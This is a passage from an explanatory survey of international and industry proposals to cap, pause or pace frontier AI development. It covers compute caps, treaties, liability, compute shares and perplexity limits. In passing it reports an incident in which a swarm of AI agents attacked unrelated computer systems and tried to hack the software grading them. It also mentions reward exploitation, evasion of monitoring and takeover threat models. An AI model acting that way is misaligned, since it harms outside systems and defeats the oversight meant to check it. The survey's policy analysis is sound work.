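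Each country would also have to prepare an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crossed the cap, and for withdrawing a dangerous model from use. Under the version in *Taking control*, regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and order companies to stop. They would rehearse this every few months, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Such a drill would test how fast a government could cut off a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would do nothing about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

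Miotti's draft treaty would only commit members to negotiate in good faith over creating an agency to check compliance, adjust the thresholds and study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy both AGI and superintelligence. In the meantime, members would review the thresholds each year in Geneva, but the text does not specify how they would vote to change them.

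The one-sentence article on sharing benefits would have members work together on "effective measures" to distribute the gains from safe AI around the world. It specifies no fund or formula, so a poorer country would have little idea what it would get for giving up advanced AI.

Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, as Wasil posted it in 2023, the ban would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. A member could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Unlike MIRI's agreement, the draft would let the departing country keep its large clusters, so it could begin a training run that the treaty forbids on the day its withdrawal took effect.

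Miotti hoped governments would move fast. *Taking control* described a scenario in which most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. None of them has signed such a treaty.

### Should an international consortium be exempt?

*Taking control* would let one developer, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), exceed the cap. MAGIC would be a laboratory run by the member countries, and would become the only AGI project in the world. Its scientists would have security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. They would study how to control advanced AI, and would build more powerful systems once they and world leaders had convincing evidence that they could do so safely. The treaty draft never mentions MAGIC. It would have its own future agency research "highly powerful" AI, but doesn't state whether the agency could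 train such systems above the cap.

An exemption is attractive mainly because it would end the race. Companies now have a reason to cut corners on safety, because a competitor may build more powerful AI first. MAGIC would have no competitors and could take as long as it needed. The exemption would also let researchers study systems more powerful than those on the market, which critics of MIRI's halt consider essential to solving alignment.

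Opponents of the exemption reply that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that this is as true of an international laboratory as of OpenAI or an army. An AI that can outwit its makers could escape from any of them. Opponents add that, wherever governments set the threshold, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects if doing so is safe, and MAGIC should not cross it either if doing so is dangerous.

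This objection considers only size, when the speed and care of the work surely matter too. A laboratory that increased its compute slightly, spent a year testing and then increased it again would be taking less risk than a company racing to a deadline. But the critics are right that an exemption would replace a fixed limit with the judgment of the one institution allowed to exceed it. Its scientists would be judging their own work, and the governments that paid for it would expect results.

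### *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan by Miotti and several colleagues, sets a much higher ceiling. It aims to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. During that time, governments would build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalries between countries. Scientists would then develop ways to measure intelligence and engineering methods for making AI safe by design, before anyone built transformative AI under human control.

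The plan caps training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP and cluster speed at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100s at full speed. Licensing begins at a hundredth of each ceiling, so a cluster of about 100 H100s would need a license. Developers would need a further license for any change that made a model more capable, however little compute it took. This would stop them from training a modest model legally and then improving it without supervision.

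According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* relies on data center inspectors, a register of chip locations, kill switches, and identity checks on cloud customers to enforce these rules. Governments would search for hidden sites using satellites, aircraft and records of electricity use. National regulators, meant to be independent of politicians, could shut down projects and permanently revoke licenses. Critics who considered China doubted that a regulator there could stay independent.

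*A Narrow Path* includes a rule that would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems, because rapid self-improvement is a likely route to superintelligence. When the authors announced the plan online, one reader thought the rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to matter. The authors replied that it applied only to "found systems", meaning software produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by people. Another reader pointed out that this describes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI model. The rule would disrupt much more research now than it would have then, because leading laboratories now use such models for a large part of their work.

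Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as more centralized than his own plan, since it would have a single international body do all frontier development. He would support it, but thinks it would take even more political will and coordination than his.

### *Keep the Future Human*

Aguirre proposes that the United States act first and negotiate afterward. The president would ask companies based in the country, doing business there or using American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. American officials would urge other governments to do the same, and could lift the pause if those governments refused. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which at first would normally be the company that sold the chips.

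The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Chips would report their use directly to the agency. Aguirre believes this would require only a few large companies to cooperate. The plan includes several ways to control known chips, but none of the methods for finding hidden ones listed in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey.

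The rules below the ceiling depend on three properties. Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it is autonomous (able to carry out long tasks without much supervision), general (useful for many kinds of work) and intelligent (as good as human experts). Aguirre would make the requirements stricter as a system combined more of them:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
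| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in use | Forbidden | Forbidden unless countries agree to lift the cap |

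AlphaFold counts as strong in intelligence only. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong in generality only, so its developer would have needed at most an approved safety case before release. Today's agents, which can work on their own for hours, would probably count as strong in all three.

Legislatures and regulators are slow (the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force), so Aguirre wants to deter developers in the meantime by making them liable for the harm they cause. Someone who sues a company for harm in the US normally has to prove that the company was at fault. Aguirre would treat making or running AI with all three properties as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, as courts already treat handling explosives, so developers would be liable even if they had been careful. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full damages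 from any company responsible, and the companies would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

A developer could return to the ordinary rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the evidence. A system would also qualify if it used at most 10²⁶ FLOP in total and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, each a tenth of the corresponding cap.

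This last exemption is generous, because the developer of an autonomous, general model as capable as an expert would escape strict liability if training had used little enough compute. Better algorithms will bring more such models under the line each year. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for the disasters Aguirre fears most, since no company could pay for the damage and there might be no survivors to sue. He says himself that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run and that regulation has to take over. His proposal would at least let courts act early, by ordering a company to stop a project that endangered the public.

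### What a speed limit adds

A cap on total compute does not limit how quickly a developer can reach it. At each plan's maximum speed, a training run would need the following time to reach the common ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP:

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁹ FLOP/s = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years

These times assume that the chips never wait for data. At 50% utilization they would double.

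*A Narrow Path*'s speed limit would constrain most developers long before its cap on total training compute did. A cluster at the limit could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so it would need about three years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and few companies would spend that long training one model. Someone who intended to break the cap would need just as long, which would give inspectors time to notice. The delay depends on how officials define a cluster. If ten linked data centers counted as ten clusters, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under four months.

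Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is meant to restrict how fast AI can run. A total cap would not stop a company from running a finished model at enormous speed, or from linking thousands of copies to work on a problem together. Aguirre worries that such a system could act too fast for people to supervise and could use its speed to improve itself. The limit would not apply to training, so a company with hardware capable of 10²¹ FLOP/s would need only the governor's permission to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than 12 days.

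The limit would still allow a model with a trillion weights to generate 50 million tokens per second, since producing one token takes about two FLOP for each weight and the limit is 10²⁰ FLOP/s. It is unclear how the limit would apply to a popular chatbot. Aguirre suggests using the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation, so a company that answered millions of unrelated questions from one site might break the rule even though each conversation used little computation.

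Aguirre's cumulative total includes the compute used to train a model, generate data with AI and produce each answer, so a developer could not avoid the cap by training a smaller model and letting it reason for a long time. But the count stops wherever a person has made a "significant change" to the data, which would give companies an incentive to argue that light editing qualifies.

### How the numbers were chosen and who could change them

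The compute totals and speeds in each plan seem to have been chosen as pairs. In Aguirre's plan, the totals for the ceiling and the reporting threshold each equal about 116 days of computing at the matching speed, and Aguirre confirms that the reporting figures are paired this way. In *A Narrow Path*, the totals for the ceiling and the licensing threshold each equal about three years of computing at the matching speed.

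He set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP because that was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote, and he adds that a higher or lower number might turn out to be justified. The figure is therefore based on what companies had already done, not on an estimate of where the danger begins. It may not hold back today's developers much, since they have learned to do more with less compute.

Aguirre expects the limit to need lowering. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at that rate, then after five years a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would match what had once taken almost 10²⁹. He concedes that a compute limit would not stay useful for long in that case. His proposed agency could lower the cap, but only with the member countries' agreement. Each reduction would hurt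 companies that had built data centers to suit the old limit, and those companies would complain to their governments. Raising the cap would require something like a mathematical proof of safety.

### From a compute cap to a ban on superintelligence

ControlAI's demands have gradually come to rely less on a single number. Its brief for governments proposes independent national regulators that would license developers based on compute and scores on tests of general intelligence. The regulators would also ban particular abilities in models of any size, such as the ability to copy themselves without authorization.

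In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on September 23, 2026, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot". The 2023 treaty draft had already banned superintelligence alongside its compute cap, but by 2026 the ban had become the main demand. A ban is easier to explain to voters than a FLOP limit, and better algorithms do not make it obsolete. Regulators would still need a way to tell, before a training run began, whether it was likely to break the law.

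## Limits that respond to evidence: conditional treaties, pacing and shares of compute

Drafters of a fixed limit have to pick a number before anyone knows what a model trained at that scale can do. Other proposals would let developers continue and test what they build, with restrictions tightened or loosened according to the results. Some campaigners who fear extinction as much as MIRI does prefer this approach, and since September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies have supported some form of it. Supporters disagree about what to measure and who should judge the results, and their plans range from pausing a single dangerous model to slowing the whole industry.

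### A treaty that pauses dangerous models

The "conditional AI safety treaty" that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would use a compute threshold to determine which models inspectors examine, rather than to cap training. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere, would choose the threshold, decide how to count compute, and revise both over time. Scholefield and colleagues do not suggest a figure. In the earlier proposals they reviewed, the threshold for regulation ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

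A developer could train above the threshold but would have to accept tests at intervals approved by an institute. Public testers would get deeper access than ordinary users, sometimes including the weights and permission to retrain the model. They would check whether people could lose control of the model, whether it might fail in other dangerous ways, and whether criminals could misuse it. Accredited private auditors could inspect the company's security and management. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much compute they used.

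If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, the treaty's members would have to make sure its developer paused work on it. Nobody else would have to stop, so a competitor whose model had passed could keep training. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory like MAGIC. They do not describe how a pause would be lifted, but presumably the developer would have to change the model or its safeguards and ask for another test.

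It is also unclear what would happen in doubtful cases. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but members have to order a pause only when the institutes determine that it does. Many models would meet neither condition, because the tests are unreliable. Rewording a question slightly can change a model's score, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Requiring a pause after doubtful results would force governments to stop nearly every large project, but not requiring one could let a dangerous model pass because nobody had tried the right test.

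One remedy is to agree in advance on results that would persuade a skeptic. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model can answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. A randomized trial with non-experts would be much better evidence, but it would probably take months and cover only one danger, and the developer might finish another model in the meantime.

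Countries would also have to trust each other's testers. Secrecy may limit each institute to testing models made in its own country, so the United States would have to accept China's assessment of a Chinese model. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organizations did similar work between them. Two governments that distrust each other can count chips and compare totals, but they have no comparable way to settle whether a risk is acceptable.

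Scholefield and colleagues recognize that governments may not sign anything until AI has caused visible harm. They want companies to start reporting incidents now, partly so that the public and politicians have evidence to respond to.

### Building the means to stop

Governments can enforce a pause only if they know where the chips are and can control their use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes building these controls before anyone needs them. Governments would track chips and their buyers, license large users, and require tamper-proof devices that stop a training run at a set number of FLOP. The suggested initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times MIRI's, but governments could change it once the controls worked. Ansari estimates that such devices would take years to develop and spread, so a government that waited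 for an emergency would get them too late.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls such preparation "building the brakes". He argues that people need time to learn how to control each new generation of AI before they build it. AI systems can do much of that research, but they need time too. Someone who opposes every way of slowing down must therefore believe that humanity will never need the extra time, or accept that everyone dies if it does.

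This argument requires much less certainty than MIRI's. People who expect AI to turn out well can still want a reliable way to slow or stop its development. But such controls could also do harm. Carlsmith is most worried that international controls would concentrate power and centralize AI development, or that democracies would unwisely weaken their position relative to authoritarian governments. Officials who could stop any large computation might also be tempted to use that power for other purposes.

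Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping, from "green-lighting", or approving further progress once it is safe. Inspectors enforcing a stop need to know only that someone is training a forbidden model, but to approve the next step they have to understand the model well enough to judge its safety, and companies may have to show their algorithms to officials from rival countries. Governments could stop first and design the approval process later. But better algorithms would make any hidden chips more useful every year, so the stop might collapse before the process was ready.

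### Plan A: advancing together in stages

Plan A attempts to do both. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that a race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and *AI 2040* describes how governments might avoid those outcomes. The group wrote a scenario because it believes most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. It recommends Plan A but does not expect governments to adopt it.

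In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029, only just in time, not to race each other to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks companies will probably be able to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

Under the deal, all AI research becomes public. Each country can then see what developers elsewhere are doing, which makes the safety rules easier to enforce and leaves nobody with a secret lead. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The group wants this because it fears that even if a single company aligned its superintelligences, the handful of people controlling them could use them to take over the world.

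The two sides also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's computing hardware. This resembles nuclear deterrence, but with data centers as the targets. A country that broke the agreement and raced ahead would risk losing its chips. Article XII of the MIRI draft contains a similar threat, but to enforce a ban on further progress rather than a shared pace.

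With these protections in place, companies in several countries make their models more capable in stages, moving on only when people can contain the current models and get useful work from them. This delays superintelligence until 2040, 11 years after the deal. Companies can sell better models throughout, so Plan A should slow economic growth less than a halt would.

Plan A's openness is risky because it would give every covert project the best methods in the world, and if Carlsmith is right, good algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous. MIRI's agreement would forbid people to publish much of the research that Plan A would require them to publish. Plan A's openness would also let governments know roughly what a covert project could achieve with a given number of chips, but that knowledge is useful only if they can also find most of the chips.

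### Starting with American companies

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested how Washington could begin without waiting for China. They belong to the group behind Plan A, and they think slower American progress would hold back Chinese companies too. Those companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer new methods to steal. They propose four measures, starting with the simplest:

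- **A temporary pause.** Companies could have to spend all their compute on running models for customers, which would leave none for training.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish.
- **A limit on the AI that does AI research.** Companies could use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
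- **A maximum level of risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a limit such as 1% existential risk per month.

The government would choose either the second or the third. The example shares in the second would leave 5% of a company's compute for everything else, including new capabilities. Auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety research, since a company would gain little by disguising capabilities work that it then had to publish. The government would also measure the newest models' capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly. The nine-month rule would instead keep the newest models from building their successors, which would delay when a model could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

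Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit would be the best option if governments could apply it well, because it would give companies a reason to choose safer methods even when these were less efficient. But a company that ran a 1% risk every month for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Nobody knows how to measure such risks accurately, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that subjective estimates would give a malicious or incompetent government more room to do damage.

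### A 15% cap on capabilities work

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) turned the idea of compute shares into a more detailed plan. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, what hardware it used and for how long. The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish each category's share of the total. An independent auditor would verify the figures.

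Some of this information is already coming out. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. It also gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

Larsen and Dean define capabilities work as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, training better models, and running AI agents that help with these tasks. A cap on training compute would not cover the agents. Conversations with customers also count if the company trains on them.

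From January 2027, a company could use no more than 15% of its compute for this work. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that at first spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. When it cuts capabilities research to about 20%, serving customers rises to 51% and other research to 11%. The company still earns money from its chips, so it loses much less than if it had to switch them off.

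Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better and better AI, by a year. They reason that any slowdown must either reduce an input to AI development, such as compute or labor, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. The cap reduces compute, leaving a company that went from 64% to 15% with less than a quarter as much for capabilities work as before. If the company's total compute tripled every year, the 15% share would equal the original amount after about 16 months. The delay in capabilities would probably be shorter, since researchers would keep finding better algorithms and use scarce compute more carefully. A year is therefore a plausible estimate, but it depends heavily on how fast companies add chips and how much they need experiments to make progress.

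The growth in chips is also the plan's main weakness compared with a fixed cap, because 15% of a growing stock of hardware keeps increasing, while a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP stays the same until someone changes it. A company constrained by the limit would have a reason to buy more chips, and regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to stop its compute allowance from rising.

Companies would also argue about which work belongs in which category. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities work crisply and that many cases are borderline. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so under their broad definition it would compete with ordinary training for the same 15%.

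They published the plan quickly and are not very confident in its details. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they argue that governments should use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's Plan S.

### Anthropic's speed limits

Leaders of AI companies have moved toward slower development without accepting a halt. In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate frontier AI much as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block deployment of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

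By September this no longer seemed enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the development of new capabilities and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

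Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two would now be very valuable. Supporters of a halt could answer that these models are also much closer to being dangerous.

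The September plan has three steps. Anthropic has committed to the first, which is to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators could come from groups such as METR, which tests AI models. With government help, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

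ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked these possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit outside evaluators too. President Trump resisted the wider push for a slowdown.

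In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to audits and admit outside evaluators. The law would also slow both AI self-improvement and the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. According to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

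In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. Like MIRI, he compares the situation to driving through fog near a cliff. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, then changed the 50 to 85 after seeing the 14-day figure. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car.

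Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because older models could continue the research during each wait. At 60 to 90 days per model, the total would be 12 to 18 months, close to what the 15% cap might achieve.

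The communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead when its leader proposed slowing AI development, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among the leading companies could also slow their competitors and protect whoever was in front. This is a good reason to have governments set the pace, but it does not show that the current pace is right.

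### Limits on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would tie the pace to a measurement of the models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before reinforcement learning. To calculate it, researchers give the model text that it has not seen. For each token, they record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

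loss = average of −ln(probability)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave every correct token a probability of 25%, its loss would be about 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. Pachocki believes that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict, and that perplexity is therefore a good way to track progress.

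OpenAI published its measurements of the logarithm of perplexity for models going back to GPT-3.5. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8.

Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman put the idea more broadly on November 30. They want companies to agree on how intelligent superintelligence should be allowed to become and to have safeguards ready before each further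 step.

Unlike FLOP, perplexity also reflects improvements in pre-training methods. If a new algorithm lets a company reach the same loss with half the compute, a FLOP cap becomes weaker but a limit on loss does not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason. A company can also monitor the loss during training and stop at the limit.

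Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of capability:

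| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but was less capable than o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. A limit on loss would have treated each of these upgrades as no progress at all.

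Kaplan's second objection is that companies could change their figures by adjusting how they train a model or how they format the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code. According to oaoage, this means outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values. A limit that applied to every company would require a shared test, probably on secret text that no company could train on.

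The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because it can teach a model to exploit flaws in the scoring. Companies that could no longer improve their pre-training would have a strong reason to do more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a strict cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially since companies under a cap would put all their effort into other methods. Given Kaplan's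 third objection, the true slowdown would likely be smaller.

Halving the speed would still be substantial, so these objections are reasons to add other measures to perplexity, as Pachocki's proposal already allows. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. A combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but it would give companies more to disagree about when the measures conflicted.

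### What waiting for evidence gains and loses

If most large models turn out to be safe, a limit that responds to evidence will be much less burdensome than a fixed one. Under the conditional treaty, a company with a harmless model would pay for its audits and carry on, while a fixed cap would forbid the same model because of its size. Regulators could relax a rule that proved too strict without waiting for the world to solve the whole alignment problem. Gradual progress may also be easier for society to absorb. Carlsmith warns that restraint can create an "overhang", in which advances build up and then reach a society that has not adapted to them. A long halt would carry more of this risk than a series of small steps.

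The drawback of a conditional limit is that governments would have to keep reaching agreement, whereas they could negotiate a fixed cap once. Every important test result could reopen the argument, often with billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to slow down, yet they disagreed about a basic measurement within two weeks of Pachocki's article, and the United States and China would start with far less trust.

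A false alarm could also do lasting harm. Carlsmith points out that badly judged restraint might provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. Regulators who feared such a backlash would want very strong evidence of danger before they acted, but that evidence may not arrive until a model can already cause a catastrophe.

Even when the evidence is clear, a response takes time. Testers have to find the problem, officials have to agree on what it means, and the company has to stop. If Amodei is right that six to twelve months could separate a harmless incident from one that takes over the internet, a government that spent a year negotiating its response would be too late. Governments could avoid some of this delay by agreeing beforehand that a particular result would trigger an automatic pause, but they would have to choose the trigger before seeing the evidence, which is the same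 problem that drafters of a fixed limit face.

The proposals also differ in what developers must do when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. A lenient reading of the conditional treaty would let them continue until testers find a danger. OpenAI's common limits would require them to stop at each limit until they could show that they understood their models and could monitor them. If companies applied OpenAI's rule strictly, it would differ from MIRI's halt mainly in where the first limit lay and how much evidence they needed to pass it.

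## The case against any cap or halt

Some opponents reject every limit described so far, including the gradual ones. They argue that society can adapt to AI as it spreads, and that limits protect the leading companies. Two other common objections apply mainly to a long halt. One is that safety researchers need new models to study, and the other is that better chips and methods would accumulate unused during the halt. Under an alternative strategy, governments would restrain the most dangerous projects without a treaty by threatening to sabotage each other's.

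### Adaptation and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for adaptation. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. After someone invents a better AI method, companies still have to build products with it, and people have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from its use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change outside it.

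Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic built a tool that predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

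If change is this slow, governments can deal with many problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose measures including early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose "nonproliferation", or rules that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. A society that relied on such rules would also be badly prepared if someone leaked a powerful model.

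Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, to answer the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified restrictions on what companies release. They agreed that slow adoption does not protect against criminals, who do not have to wait for organizations to change. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Free software that finds security flaws far faster than any person can has been available for years, and it became a standard tool for defense. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI.

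Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nuclear nonproliferation worked, as far as it did, because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. That is too strong for frontier training, which depends on chips from a handful of suppliers, but it is true of finished models, and they point out that freely available ones are only months behind the best. They challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models or restrict the movement of researchers between countries. The MIRI draft sets out its limits more clearly than most proposals. Officials would approve $10,000 training runs and track where former AI researchers work, which would hardly reassure Kapoor and Narayanan.

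Scher and colleagues reply that defense will not always be possible. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get capable AI before their targets are secure. Superintelligence could also create new dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation, and a single one that nobody could defend against might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition for hospitals, schools and power grids, and concede that governments have so far done little to make society resilient.

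The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, disputes these premises in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it. The first point matters most inside AI companies, which can use a new model for research as soon as they have trained it. The agents in the incident that alarmed Amodei also attacked outside computers whose owners had not adopted them. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but not to expect safety from a model that escapes its developer's control. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea.

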